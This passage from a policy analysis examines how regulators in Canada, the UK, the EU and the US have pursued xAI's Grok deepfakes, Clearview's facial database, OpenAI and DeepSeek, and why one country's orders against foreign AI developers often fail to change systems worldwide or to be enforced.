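The companies' main legal defence in Canada was that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". In their view, the person who types the request collects and uses the personal information, and Grok only carries out the instruction. They added that users make images for personal or artistic purposes, which Canadian privacy law does not regulate.

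The Canadian office replied that X and xAI developed the tool, host it and offer it as part of a business. Their privacy policies also say they collect what users upload and post. The companies were therefore accountable for the images even though users had asked for them.

Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, took the companies' side on this question in January, which the Irish Examiner called a break with other ministers. xAI has also made the argument in court. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November it had brought at least three lawsuits against users.

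Users who deliberately make such images bear responsibility, but this doesn't clear the companies. The January changes are the best evidence against their defence, because xAI could restrict what Grok produced for everyone without users changing their behaviour. It therefore had some control over the harm from the start. UK law now holds both users and companies accountable. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, and platforms have duties to limit the spread of illegal images.

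### Did the safeguards hold?

The safeguards seem to have reduced the number of images without stopping them. X reported that violations had halved, but the Canadian office found that people could still make and share sexualised deepfakes on X.

xAI then went further. In response to the office's preliminary findings, it said it had improved Grok's ability to recognise requests to remove clothing and to detect images of minors. It stopped non-paying users from making images in the main image section of standalone Grok and limited how many they could make in the chat section. These measures have a clearer connection to the Canadian case than those of January, because xAI described them in its reply to the regulator. However, xAI may have planned some of them already.

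In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were also publicly available. Wired found existing images rather than getting Grok to make new ones, so its discovery is stronger evidence of poor removal than of a failed filter.

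Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January about its new restrictions, because users could still make such images through the standalone app and website. It also accuses the companies of being slow to block "jailbreak" prompts, which trick a model into ignoring its rules. Its case relies heavily on press investigations, and no court has ruled on the claims. The company says it tests its protections and adjusts them as people find new ways around them.

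Virginia also argues that restricting image generation to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". This is a fair criticism of the paywall alone, but xAI said the same day that it had blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised deepfakes for anyone, so the criticism depends on how often that block failed.

Ofcom may have better evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok on X that month and in March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom has not published the results.

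### The gap in UK law

Ofcom can investigate how X handled Grok's images, but it cannot investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal ones. The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a conversation between one user and a chatbot can fall outside all three groups. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or users can share it with others on the same service.

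Even when the Act covers a pornographic image in a private chat, it requires the chatbot's developer only to keep children from seeing it. The developer has no duty under the Act to protect the person pictured. Ofcom said it was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, but it has not announced a case.

This division is awkward in the case of the "Edit Image" button, because a user could start with a photograph on X, alter it on xAI's website and post the result back on X. Ofcom can examine the risk on X before and after the edit, but not the creation of an illegal image on xAI's website.

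The ICO's investigation covers some of these gaps. The regulator is examining both X and xAI, including whether they built proper safeguards into Grok's design (ICO, 2026). It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two regulators say they are in close contact, but each will reach its own decision.

In July, Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. Her private lawsuit seeks an outcome that Ofcom said it had no power to pursue.

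Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X on 14 October. It had found that, under certain conditions, accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, so Ofcom stopped examining the company's duties to protect children from harmful content and made no finding on them, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

This was an improvement, but Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. The case now focuses on whether X protected people from illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year. It must issue a provisional decision and consider X's response before it can fine X, so a final decision is unlikely to come soon.

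### The EU's new ban

On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Koever explains that it applies to general chatbots as well as purpose-built "nudification" apps, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

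The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. National governments and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Grok's images probably helped build support for the ban, although smaller nudification apps had been causing scandals for years.

The Commission's earlier investigation concerns X's duties as a platform. The ban fills a gap by applying directly to whoever provides the AI system, including xAI. Inadequate safeguards on Grok could now put xAI in breach of a binding EU rule. The ban can also apply to someone who downloads an open model and removes its protections, because the law treats the modified version as a new system.

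Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules when it has not fully enforced those it already has. The slow pace of the Commission's case supports this concern. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is also challenging an unrelated €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act, with US government support. But faster enforcement of the older law would not have given the Commission the same direct power over xAI's standalone service.

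National authorities will enforce the EU's ban on AI nudification tools alongside the Commission's AI Office, so the ban could lead to more parallel cases. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

When the ban began, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps through their services. A day later, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

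## Can one country's order change a system used everywhere?

One country's order can change a system used everywhere, but usually only when the developer wants to keep that country's market and a local version would cost more than a worldwide change. For most of the orders against Clearview, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, at least one of these conditions was missing. The developers mostly made a local change, left the market or ignored the order.

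### Which remedies stop at the border

| Remedy | Can a developer confine it to one country? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Yes | Pay it and leave the product alone |
| Notice to users | Yes | Show different text to users in that country |
| Age check | Yes | Add a step at sign-up there |
| Geoblocking | Yes, by design | Refuse connections from that country |
| Deletion of residents' data | Partly | Easy for account holders, hard for people in scraped data |
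| Change to training data or to the AI model | Only at high cost | Train and run a second model |
| Destruction of an AI model | No | One model serves every country |

Items at the top of this list differ from those at the bottom in how early the developer must split the product into two versions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls this split "forking". A late fork changes only the surface of the product. Tesla, for example, used a software update to cut back its driver-assistance features in the EU and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An early fork changes the data or the training, which leaves the company with two products to maintain.

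For a late fork, the developer needs to know only roughly where each user is. It can check the user's IP address, sell through a national app store or ask the user. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap as long as regulators accept good-faith efforts. If regulators punished every mistake, developers would have to pay for stricter checks.

Deleting residents' data is harder because scraped data rarely records where anyone lives. A developer knows roughly where its account holders are, but a photograph or an old forum post may give no clue. To sort the people in its data by country, the developer would have to find out more about all of them, including people the order does not protect.

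Training is different because each text or image slightly adjusts the same billions of numerical settings, so no separate part of the finished model holds the data from one country's people. The reliable way to remove that data is to take it out of the training set and train again. The developer can then offer the new model everywhere or run both the old and new models. Running both means paying for training twice, and Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, a 2020 model that is small by current standards.

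A second model offered only in one country would protect users there, but it may not protect people from that country who appear in the original model's training data. If a developer trained a model without Italians' data and offered it only in Italy, the original model would still hold what it had learned about Italians, and someone in Spain could ask it about them.

Some changes to a model's behaviour are much cheaper. A developer can adjust a finished model with a little extra training, or filter its answers in some countries and not others. It can also withdraw a model from one country, but it cannot destroy the model there and keep it elsewhere. None of the authorities that acted against these four developers appears to have ordered one to destroy a trained AI model.

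### Can Clearview tell whose faces it holds?

Clearview collects facial data regardless of where people are. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia called the technology "completely indifferent to location". When four Canadian privacy commissioners told the company in 2021 to delete the facial data of people in Canada, it said this was impossible.

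A year earlier, Clearview had told American courts that it was filtering out Illinois. Private parties had sued under that state's biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get consent before collecting face data. The lawsuits are not parallel enforcement, because no authority brought them, but the filters are the best evidence of what Clearview can do.

Clearview said it had built a "geofence" around Illinois, according to MediaPost's *Clearview Won't Use Facial Recognition Technology On Photos Connected To Illinois*. It stopped making face templates from photos whose metadata, the information stored with an image file, linked them to Illinois. It also skipped photos on servers with Illinois internet addresses and on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs.

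Clearview later settled one of the lawsuits with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, it must keep filtering for five years, but only pictures whose location tag or other metadata places them in Illinois. It must hide these pictures from search results and stop using them, but it doesn't have to delete them. It also agreed to delete its older face templates, but it may create them again as long as it works only for government agencies, which the Illinois law exempts.

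These filters miss a great deal. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter typically strip the metadata from pictures people post, as Sophos' *Clearview AI won't sell vast faceprint collection to private companies* points out, and those sites supplied many of Clearview's images. The filters also rely on where a picture comes from rather than where the person in it lives. A Chicago resident's holiday photograph from Paris, posted on Instagram, stays in the search results because nothing connects it to Illinois, while a photograph of a French tourist tagged in Chicago is hidden. No public test appears to show how often either error happens.

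The settlement also gives Illinois residents an opt-out form, which avoids this problem by matching people's faces rather than their locations. A resident submits a photograph, and Clearview uses it to block matching pictures and avoid collecting new ones. This should be more accurate, but it helps only people who have heard of Clearview and are willing to send it a picture. Clearview promised to spend $50,000 on online advertisements telling residents about the form.

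A filter for France might work better than the one for Illinois, because French websites are often in French and have a national domain ending. It would still misclassify some French speakers in Belgium or Switzerland as people in France. British Columbia would be about as hard to filter for as Illinois, because it shares a language with most of its neighbours.

Clearview's claim is therefore right about complete deletion but not partial deletion. When British Columbia's commissioner asked about the Illinois measures, Clearview said, without explaining why, that it could not take similar steps in the province. It also said that such measures would not "ensure compliance" with the commissioners' recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban*. That was a fair answer to a demand for complete deletion. But the binding order that followed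 required only "best efforts", and the Court of Appeal upheld it in February 2026.

An order's strictness therefore affects how far it reaches. Clearview could meet a "best efforts" order with a filter for one country. To be certain that no resident of that country remained in its database, it would have to delete every face whose country of residence it could not determine, which might be most of them. This may be why Clearview, as Burt reports, told the British courts that a deletion order could end its business, even though it had described British Columbians as only a tiny share of its data.

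### A simple model of the developer's choice

Suppose that each country's market is worth *m* to a developer. A local version that satisfies one country's order costs *l*, and a worldwide change that satisfies every order costs *g*. If *n* countries issue orders, the developer has three ways to respond:

- make local versions, at a cost of *n* × *l*
- leave those markets, at a cost of *n* × *m*
- change the product worldwide, at a cost of *g*.

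The developer chooses the cheapest option. In an invented example, *m* is €10 million, *l* is €4 million and *g* is €12 million. If two countries issue orders, the developer makes two local versions for €8 million, because the worldwide change would cost €12 million. If five countries issue orders, local versions would cost €20 million, so the developer makes the worldwide change.

Now suppose that a local version costs 14. After a single order, the developer leaves, because losing the market costs 10 and a worldwide change costs 12. After five orders, it makes the worldwide change, which still costs 12, because leaving five markets would cost 50 and making five local versions would cost 70.

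In general, the worldwide change is cheapest once *n* times the smaller of *l* and *m* exceeds *g*. That takes four orders when *l* is 4, but only two when *l* is 14. Expensive local versions therefore lead to a worldwide change after fewer orders, but they also make a country acting alone more likely to lose the product.

The developer can also ignore an order. If the authority can block access, the developer then loses the value of that market. It also loses the collectable penalty, which is the part of a fine that the authority could in practice make it pay. If the authority can neither block access nor collect a fine, ignoring the order costs nothing and is always the cheapest response, even if five such authorities issue orders. If the authority could collect a fine of 3 but could not block the product, the developer would pay the fine instead of spending 4 on a local version.

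The example with five orders assumes that they arrive together. Uncoordinated authorities usually act months or years apart. A developer that handled each order as it came would pay 4 each time, or 20 in total, without ever comparing that total with 12. It could also reuse much of its first local version in later ones, making them cheaper. Both effects make a worldwide change less likely. Conflicting demands do too, because there may be no single change that satisfies all the authorities.

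### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, describes how EU rules can change products worldwide without any agreement between governments. This "Brussels effect" depends on five conditions:

- The market is large enough that global companies cannot afford to leave it.
- The government has the capacity to regulate.
- It has the political will to set strict rules.
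- The rules concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers and not capital.
- The company cannot divide its product between markets, or does not find it worthwhile.

Bradford considers the last condition the most useful for explaining why companies sometimes follow one standard and sometimes several. The obstacle to dividing a product may be legal, as with a global merger that cannot go ahead in only some countries. It may also be technical, or economic if separate versions would sacrifice too many economies of scale. Some companies also want a single global brand, or do not want to tell customers elsewhere that they get less protection than Europeans.

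The cost model gives the same result for one large market. If *m* is 30, *l* is 14 and *g* is 12, a single order produces a worldwide change. If *l* is only 4, the developer makes a local version, however large the market is. A large market keeps the developer from leaving, but whether people elsewhere benefit depends on the cost of making a separate local version.

The two accounts differ when many small countries act. A developer would make a local version costing 4 for one market worth 50, but five separate markets worth 10 each could lead it to change the system worldwide, because five local versions would cost 20. Separate enforcement can therefore have a wider effect, but only if each country requires its own version. If one version satisfies all five, they are effectively a single market. Bradford also notes that EU investigations often prompt copycat cases abroad, which would increase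 the number of orders.

The EU has little influence over Clearview under either account. Bradford argues that companies adapt in order to sell to Europeans. A company with no European customers lacks that incentive, even though its database contains many Europeans' faces.

### Software is often cheap to vary

Websites offer strong evidence that companies can treat countries differently. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular sites from ten countries and counted their connections to companies that track users. The same sites made 50.5% fewer of these connections when the visitor was in the EU. Only 28% showed cookie banners in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law has a moderate Brussels effect but acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in Europe while tracking continues elsewhere.

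The study probably overstates the difference European users experience, because its main comparison did not involve clicking on the banners, and many people accept tracking when a site asks. But the study shows how easily one company can run two sets of rules on the same website.

AI developers can also limit a restriction to certain places. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), X announced two restrictions on Grok on the same day in January 2026. The first was broad and stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. The second blocked users from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such pictures are illegal. X was therefore technically able to apply both broad and geographically limited restrictions to the same product.

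The objection is weaker for orders about training, because training separate versions of a model is expensive. However, developers can often respond to a complaint about training without retraining the model, as OpenAI does with its blocklist of personal details. If authorities accept such filters, they should expect local changes more often than worldwide ones.

### How the four developers responded

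| Developer and remedy | Geographic reach | Outcome | Does the cost model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview: European fines and deletion orders | One country each | No known payment; no proof of deletion | Yes: ignored |
| Clearview: Canadian orders to stop and delete | One province each | Had already left Canada; disputed the orders | Partly: leaving did not end the case |
| Clearview: private lawsuits in Illinois | Filters for Illinois; private customers dropped worldwide | Settlement, with a US-wide ban on most private customers | Partly |
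| OpenAI: Italian demand for age verification | Italy | Added for users in Italy only | Yes: local version |
| OpenAI: Italian demand for a training notice | All users | Notice shown before sign-up | Yes, if the worldwide change was cheap |
| DeepSeek: Italian privacy ban | Italy | App withdrawn before the order; website stayed open | Partly |
| DeepSeek: South Korean corrections | Downloads stopped in South Korea; reach of corrections unclear | App returned to stores | Yes: adapted to stay |
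| DeepSeek: Italian consumer case | Mainly Italy | Promised warnings and terms in Italian | Yes: local version |
| xAI and X: January limits on images | Partly worldwide, partly only where illegal | Fewer sexualised images, but not none | No: most pressure was informal |
| xAI and X: Canadian recommendation to suspend the image tool | All X and xAI products | Refused | Yes: ignored |

A "yes" in this table is weak evidence because none of the companies has published what a market was worth to it or what a change would have cost. Without those figures, almost any response can be made to look rational by choosing estimates afterwards.

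OpenAI's response to Italy is a better test because the company, the country and the date were the same for both remedies. OpenAI confined age verification to Italy but showed the training notice to everyone. The cost model explains this difference well, because showing more people a notice costs almost nothing, whereas checking ages through an outside company adds costs and may drive users away. So the cost of extending a remedy worldwide mattered more than the number of countries that had asked for it.

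### Where the model fails

The cost model counts orders, but xAI first restricted Grok's images before any country had blocked the chatbot. The model also leaves out app stores, which can threaten a developer with a much larger loss than most governments can.

The model also treats each country as a single authority with a single demand, but DeepSeek dealt with two regulators in Italy. It largely resisted the privacy regulator but made a deal with the consumer regulator, whose demands were easy to meet. The privacy regulator set no conditions for lifting its ban, so DeepSeek had no approved local version to build and *l* had no value. Even allowing for these differences, the model does not explain why DeepSeek removed its app from Italian stores but left its website open, which was neither leaving nor staying.

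Clearview's response to Illinois also reached beyond the state. Besides filtering out the state's pictures, it cancelled its contracts with private customers all over the world. The Illinois law exempts government contractors, and Clearview AI's *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* argues that the exemption covered the company's whole business once it had only government customers. The worldwide change was therefore a way out of a local law, and it probably cost Clearview little because the company sold mainly to the police.

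The model fails most seriously for people who are not the developer's customers, because it assumes that the dispute ends when the developer leaves the market. Clearview stopped selling in Canada but continued to collect images of Canadians' faces, and its exit left the authorities with less leverage over it. Chatbots raise the same problem. When OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in 2023, users elsewhere could still get any information OpenAI's models had learned about Italians.

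## Can an authority enforce its decision against a foreign developer?

An authority can usually enforce a decision only when the developer has money, customers or staff within its reach. Courts in the UK and Canada have accepted that their countries' privacy laws cover Clearview, but there is no sign that any foreign authority has collected a fine from the company or made it delete its images of a country's residents.

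An authority can enforce its decision against a foreign developer only if the country's law covers what the developer did, the decision survives any challenge in court, and someone can make the developer pay or obey.

| Case | Does the law apply? | Did the courts uphold the decision? | Did the developer obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Clearview | Yes, but Clearview has appealed | Not yet decided | No sign of payment or deletion |
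| British Columbia and Clearview | Yes | Yes, in February 2026; Clearview has asked to appeal | Had already left Canada; no proof of deletion |
| Alberta and Clearview | Yes | Largely, in May 2025, but part of the privacy rules fell | Had already left Canada; no proof of deletion |
| EU fines against Clearview | Yes, according to each authority | No court ruling known | No sign of payment |
| Italy and OpenAI | Yes, according to the authority | No; a Rome court annulled the fine | Guaranteed the full fine during the appeal |

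Italy could have collected its €15 million fine from OpenAI if the decision had survived in court. The Dutch authority's fine against Clearview is apparently final, but the authority has no obvious way to collect it.

### Does British law cover Clearview?

Clearview appealed against the ICO's 2022 fine and deletion order to the First-tier Tribunal, which reviews regulators' decisions. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that the ICO had lacked jurisdiction to issue either. It accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in the UK, but held that data protection law did not cover that work because the company served foreign police and security agencies, not because it was based abroad.

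The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. The case depended on what the GDPR means by excluding activities "outside the scope of Union law". *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025) limited the exclusion to activities over which EU member states have kept control. The tribunal rejected Clearview's argument that the exclusion also covers a private company whose work "intersects" with the core functions of a foreign state. It also rejected the ICO's own reading, although the regulator won on three of its four grounds, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

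The Upper Tribunal then sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. More than four years after the fine, no British court has ruled on whether Clearview broke the law or whether the fine was the right size.

Clearview had obtained permission for a further appeal by 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal in London heard the case in October 2026 and does not appear to have given judgment by early December. It has three questions to decide.

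One point in dispute is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. The company says its technology does not. The Upper Tribunal held that monitoring needs no human watcher. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can be enough if someone may later use the data to profile a person, even if that someone is a different organisation.

The judges must also decide whether Clearview's work is related to monitoring by its clients. The Upper Tribunal read "related to" broadly enough to include a company that supplies data for someone else's monitoring. The CNIL had read the same words in a similar way, but Clearview disputes this interpretation.

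The last question is whether work for foreign states is exempt. Clearview relied in the Upper Tribunal on comity, the principle that one country's courts should respect the official acts of another. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case in support of the ICO, replies that only governments can claim this kind of protection. It also says that Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities, according to Rijo, whose account of the appeal relies on the group's written argument.

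Clearview's comity argument has some merit, because deleting British faces would affect what an American police officer could find. But the ICO directed its order at Clearview and required nothing of any police force. If Clearview won on this point, a data company could avoid British privacy law by selling only to foreign governments.

According to Privacy International, Clearview loses if the court finds that the company itself monitors behaviour. Even if the court finds that it does not, Clearview must still win on one of the other two questions. The court is interpreting both the UK and EU versions of the GDPR, but its ruling will not bind EU authorities, so the EU fines would stand even if Clearview won.

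### What did the Canadian courts decide?

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia had an easier question to decide about the period before July 2020, when Clearview still offered its service in the province. Clearview argued that a regulator loses its power over a company that has left the province. The court disagreed, because otherwise a company could avoid the consequences of its past conduct by leaving. An Alberta judge had made the same point a year earlier.

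Clearview's main technical argument was that its software ignored location, so any contact with British Columbia was incidental. The court reasoned that a business which depends on collecting faces from everywhere, and says it cannot exclude British Columbia, needs access to the province. It therefore found a "real and substantial connection" between Clearview and British Columbia for the period after July 2020, even though the company had no customers there.

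Clearview warned that, on this reasoning, collecting one photograph of one person would bring a company under the province's law. The court answered that the case concerned systematic collection on an enormous scale. That answer settles Clearview's case but leaves open how much collection is enough, which would matter to a smaller developer.

The company also complained that it could face competing regulators. The court relied on an earlier securities fraud case, in which Canada's Supreme Court endorsed the view that overlapping action by several regulators was "a feature, not a flaw". Under that approach, an authority with a sufficient connection to the conduct can act, even if another authority's connection is stronger. This is the clearest judicial support for parallel enforcement in any of the Clearview cases.

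On 8 May 2025, a lower court, Alberta's Court of King's Bench, ruled on a similar order. The judge accepted that Alberta's law applied and that a reasonable person would not consider Clearview's purpose appropriate.

However, Clearview won on freedom of expression. Alberta's exception for "publicly available" information covered only publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. The judge accepted the commissioner's narrow reading of the exception and found that, read this way, it restricted too much expression. It excluded nearly everything on the internet, including material that people had posted without privacy settings, and this affected search engines as well as Clearview, according to Canadian Lawyer. The judge therefore struck out the words that tied "publication" to magazines, books and newspapers.

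The victory probably helps other companies more than it helps Clearview. A search engine might now be able to use public web pages without asking permission from everyone named on them, but it would still need a reasonable purpose, which is a separate test that Clearview failed.

British Columbia's regulation also refers to magazines, books and newspapers, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld an equally narrow reading. The court did not decide the same constitutional question. It said that judges may use Canada's constitutional rights to interpret a provision only if the wording is ambiguous, and it agreed that this wording was unambiguous. The two courts therefore agree about Clearview, but the free-expression issue remains unsettled across Canada.

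In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, according to the court's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). No decision on that request appears to be public. Clearview has also challenged Québec's order, but the Ontario Bar Association found no ruling on the merits of that challenge.

When the British Columbia court called the commissioner's order "enforceable", it meant only that the words "best efforts" were clear enough for Clearview to follow. It did not consider whether anyone could enforce the order in the United States.

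### Why American courts do not collect foreign fines

American courts follow an old rule against carrying out another country's punishments. Chief Justice John Marshall stated it in 1825, in a case about a slave ship called the *Antelope*. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court said that a law is penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public, but not if its purpose is to compensate a person who suffered harm.

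Most US states have a version of a uniform law that helps people collect on foreign court judgments. It covers most awards of money but leaves out taxes, fines and other penalties.

The rule rests on the idea that a government's power to punish ends at its border. It also means judges don't have to decide which foreign policies deserve their help. American regulators face similar obstacles when they try to collect penalties abroad.

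A GDPR fine is clearly a penalty, because a regulator imposes it to punish and deter, and the money goes to the state. A 2021 study for the EDPB warned that countries including the US might not enforce such fines without a treaty, and EU countries have no suitable treaty with the US, according to Solomon. Italy's state lawyers recommended in 2024 that the Garante hire an American law firm. There is no public sign of an American lawsuit to collect the fine.

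People who won compensation from Clearview in a European court would have a better chance of enforcing the award in America, because compensation is not a penalty. An American court could still refuse to help if it thought the European court lacked proper jurisdiction over a company without an office or customers there. One person's award might also be too small to justify the cost of trying.

Deletion orders face a different obstacle, because the uniform law covers only money. For example, a court in British Columbia ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement in the US because the order conflicted with an American law protecting websites from liability for other people's content.

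The Canadian order still bound Google in Canada, where it has offices and sells advertising. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia cited the same litigation to show that the province's courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign internet company. Jurisdiction alone gives the commissioner much less leverage over Clearview, which has no business in Canada to protect.

### What else can an authority do?

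**Daily penalties** make delay more expensive only for a company that expects to pay. France's daily penalty only added to a debt it already could not collect. American courts sometimes enforce French daily penalties. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed enforcement of one in a copyright dispute because it served a private person's claim. That decision is unlikely to help the CNIL, whose penalty goes to the French state.

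**Personal liability** could let an authority pursue a company's directors when it cannot enforce a decision against the company. The Dutch authority told Solomon it was investigating whether Clearview's directors were personally responsible for the company's breaches. It also urged lawmakers to consider criminal penalties. An American court would be no more willing to collect a Dutch fine from a director than from the company. But a director might own property in Europe or want to travel there, and could not withdraw from the market as the company did. The authority has not announced any sanctions against a director.

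Criminal complaints put more pressure on individuals. In October 2025, noyb filed one with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states set criminal penalties for data protection violations, and Austria's law allows up to a year in prison for some deliberate misuse of personal data. noyb hopes the managers could face arrest if they travel to Europe.

Extradition from the US is unlikely. Treaties generally require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and collecting public photographs is not clearly a crime in the US. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, which a regulator does not need to do before ordering deletion. A criminal complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and no charges against Clearview in Austria are publicly known. The threat of prosecution may still make Clearview's managers avoid Europe, but that would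 not remove anyone's photographs from the database.

Sanctions on local customers are easier to enforce than sanctions on a foreign developer because the customers are within the authority's jurisdiction. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview could bring heavy penalties, and Sweden's authority had already acted against the Swedish police for using the app. These measures help keep Clearview out of Europe, but the company can manage without European customers because its main clients are American public bodies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

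**Blocking** works best against services that local people use. Indonesia and Malaysia could cut off Grok without collecting any money from xAI, and both companies behind Grok risked losing users there. A block does much less against Clearview, because even if people in France can't open its website, its software can still collect their photographs from American social networks.

Authorities can also ask a regulator in the developer's home country for help. The CNIL reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Clearview, but no FTC case has resulted. The FTC enforces American consumer protection law and would have to find a breach of American law before taking action itself.

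Blocking is probably the strongest of these tools against a chatbot company with many local users. None of them looks strong against Clearview, although holding its managers personally liable would at least affect something they may value.

### Can people sue Clearview at home instead?

American claimants can reach Clearview's assets, and they have obtained more from the company than European regulators have. After the press exposed Clearview in January 2020, people sued it in Illinois and New York, and the courts consolidated eleven of the cases in Illinois (*In re Clearview AI*, Judge Hamilton, 2026). The defendants also included Clearview's two founders, its general counsel and Macy's, a former customer. American law therefore let the claimants pursue individuals and customers, which European authorities are still exploring ways to do.

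Even there, the first settlement talks failed because Clearview could not afford a large payment. The retired judge who mediated the talks said the company could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. If that is right, a treaty would not have made Clearview's €95.7 million in EU fines collectable. The authorities would have competed for the limited assets of a company that might go bankrupt.

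The two sides instead agreed to give the claimants the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview. The claimants valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, making the stake worth about $51.75 million. They would receive its value if Clearview went public or was bought. A court-appointed official could also sell the claim or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval in March 2025. Clearview's lawyer told the appeals court that the company had begun setting money aside.

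Under the settlement, each person in Illinois would receive ten shares of the money, each person in California, New York or Virginia would receive five, and each person elsewhere in the US would receive one. Illinois residents had the strongest claim because their state's biometric privacy law allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

On 13 July 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled the approval of the settlement and sent the case back to the trial court. The court objected that everyone who had approved the unequal shares on the claimants' behalf belonged to one of the favoured states. Nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would receive one share, so the court could not tell whether the division was fair. It did not reject the unequal shares themselves.

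Critics had also objected that the settlement put no new limits on Clearview and would pay people more if its business grew. Hamilton found that neither objection required the court to reject the deal. The claimants would probably have needed a trial to get an order against Clearview's practices, and the trial might have used up the company's money. That reasoning makes sense for people seeking compensation, but payments that rise with Clearview's business are a poor substitute for people who want it to delete images of their faces.

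Clearview changes its behaviour when American law clearly requires it. It has extended its opt-out form or stopped doing business in other states to comply with new privacy laws, including those of California and Virginia. American lawsuits are therefore effective, but only against conduct that American law prohibits. The critics could not name an American statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated, even though European authorities had found the same business unlawful several times.

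The federal case also covers only people in the United States. Europeans could try to bring their own claims in American courts, but they would have to show that American law protects them.

### Pressure from Washington

Since 2025, the US government has opposed some foreign regulation of American technology companies. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Trump described some foreign taxes, fines and rules on these companies as "extortion" and threatened tariffs in response. The White House argued that foreign governments were taking money from successful American businesses and interfering with American sovereignty.

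Free speech became the other main argument. In August 2025, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to major technology companies about the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. He warned that censoring Americans, or weakening their privacy and security, to satisfy a foreign government could break American law. The warning makes a worldwide change riskier for an American developer, but it would not obviously apply to a change that affected only people abroad, such as a filter for French faces.

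The conflict grew after the European Commission fined X in December 2025, in a case unrelated to Grok. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the US, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the CCDH, the nonprofit that later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made.

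The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its rules applied equally to all companies. French President Emmanuel Macron called the visa bans intimidation, but the US government did not change its position.

In January 2026, as British ministers considered whether regulators might block X over Grok, Sarah Rogers of the US State Department said that nothing was off the table in defending free speech. The British government replied that its concern was the abuse of women and children.

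European regulators have not singled out American companies in the AI cases. Italy's restriction on DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has lasted far longer than its block on ChatGPT. Equal rules still fall more heavily on American companies, because Americans own most of the largest platforms. The free-speech argument against action on Grok's images is weak, because sexual images of children are illegal in the US too and American states are suing the companies over the same conduct.

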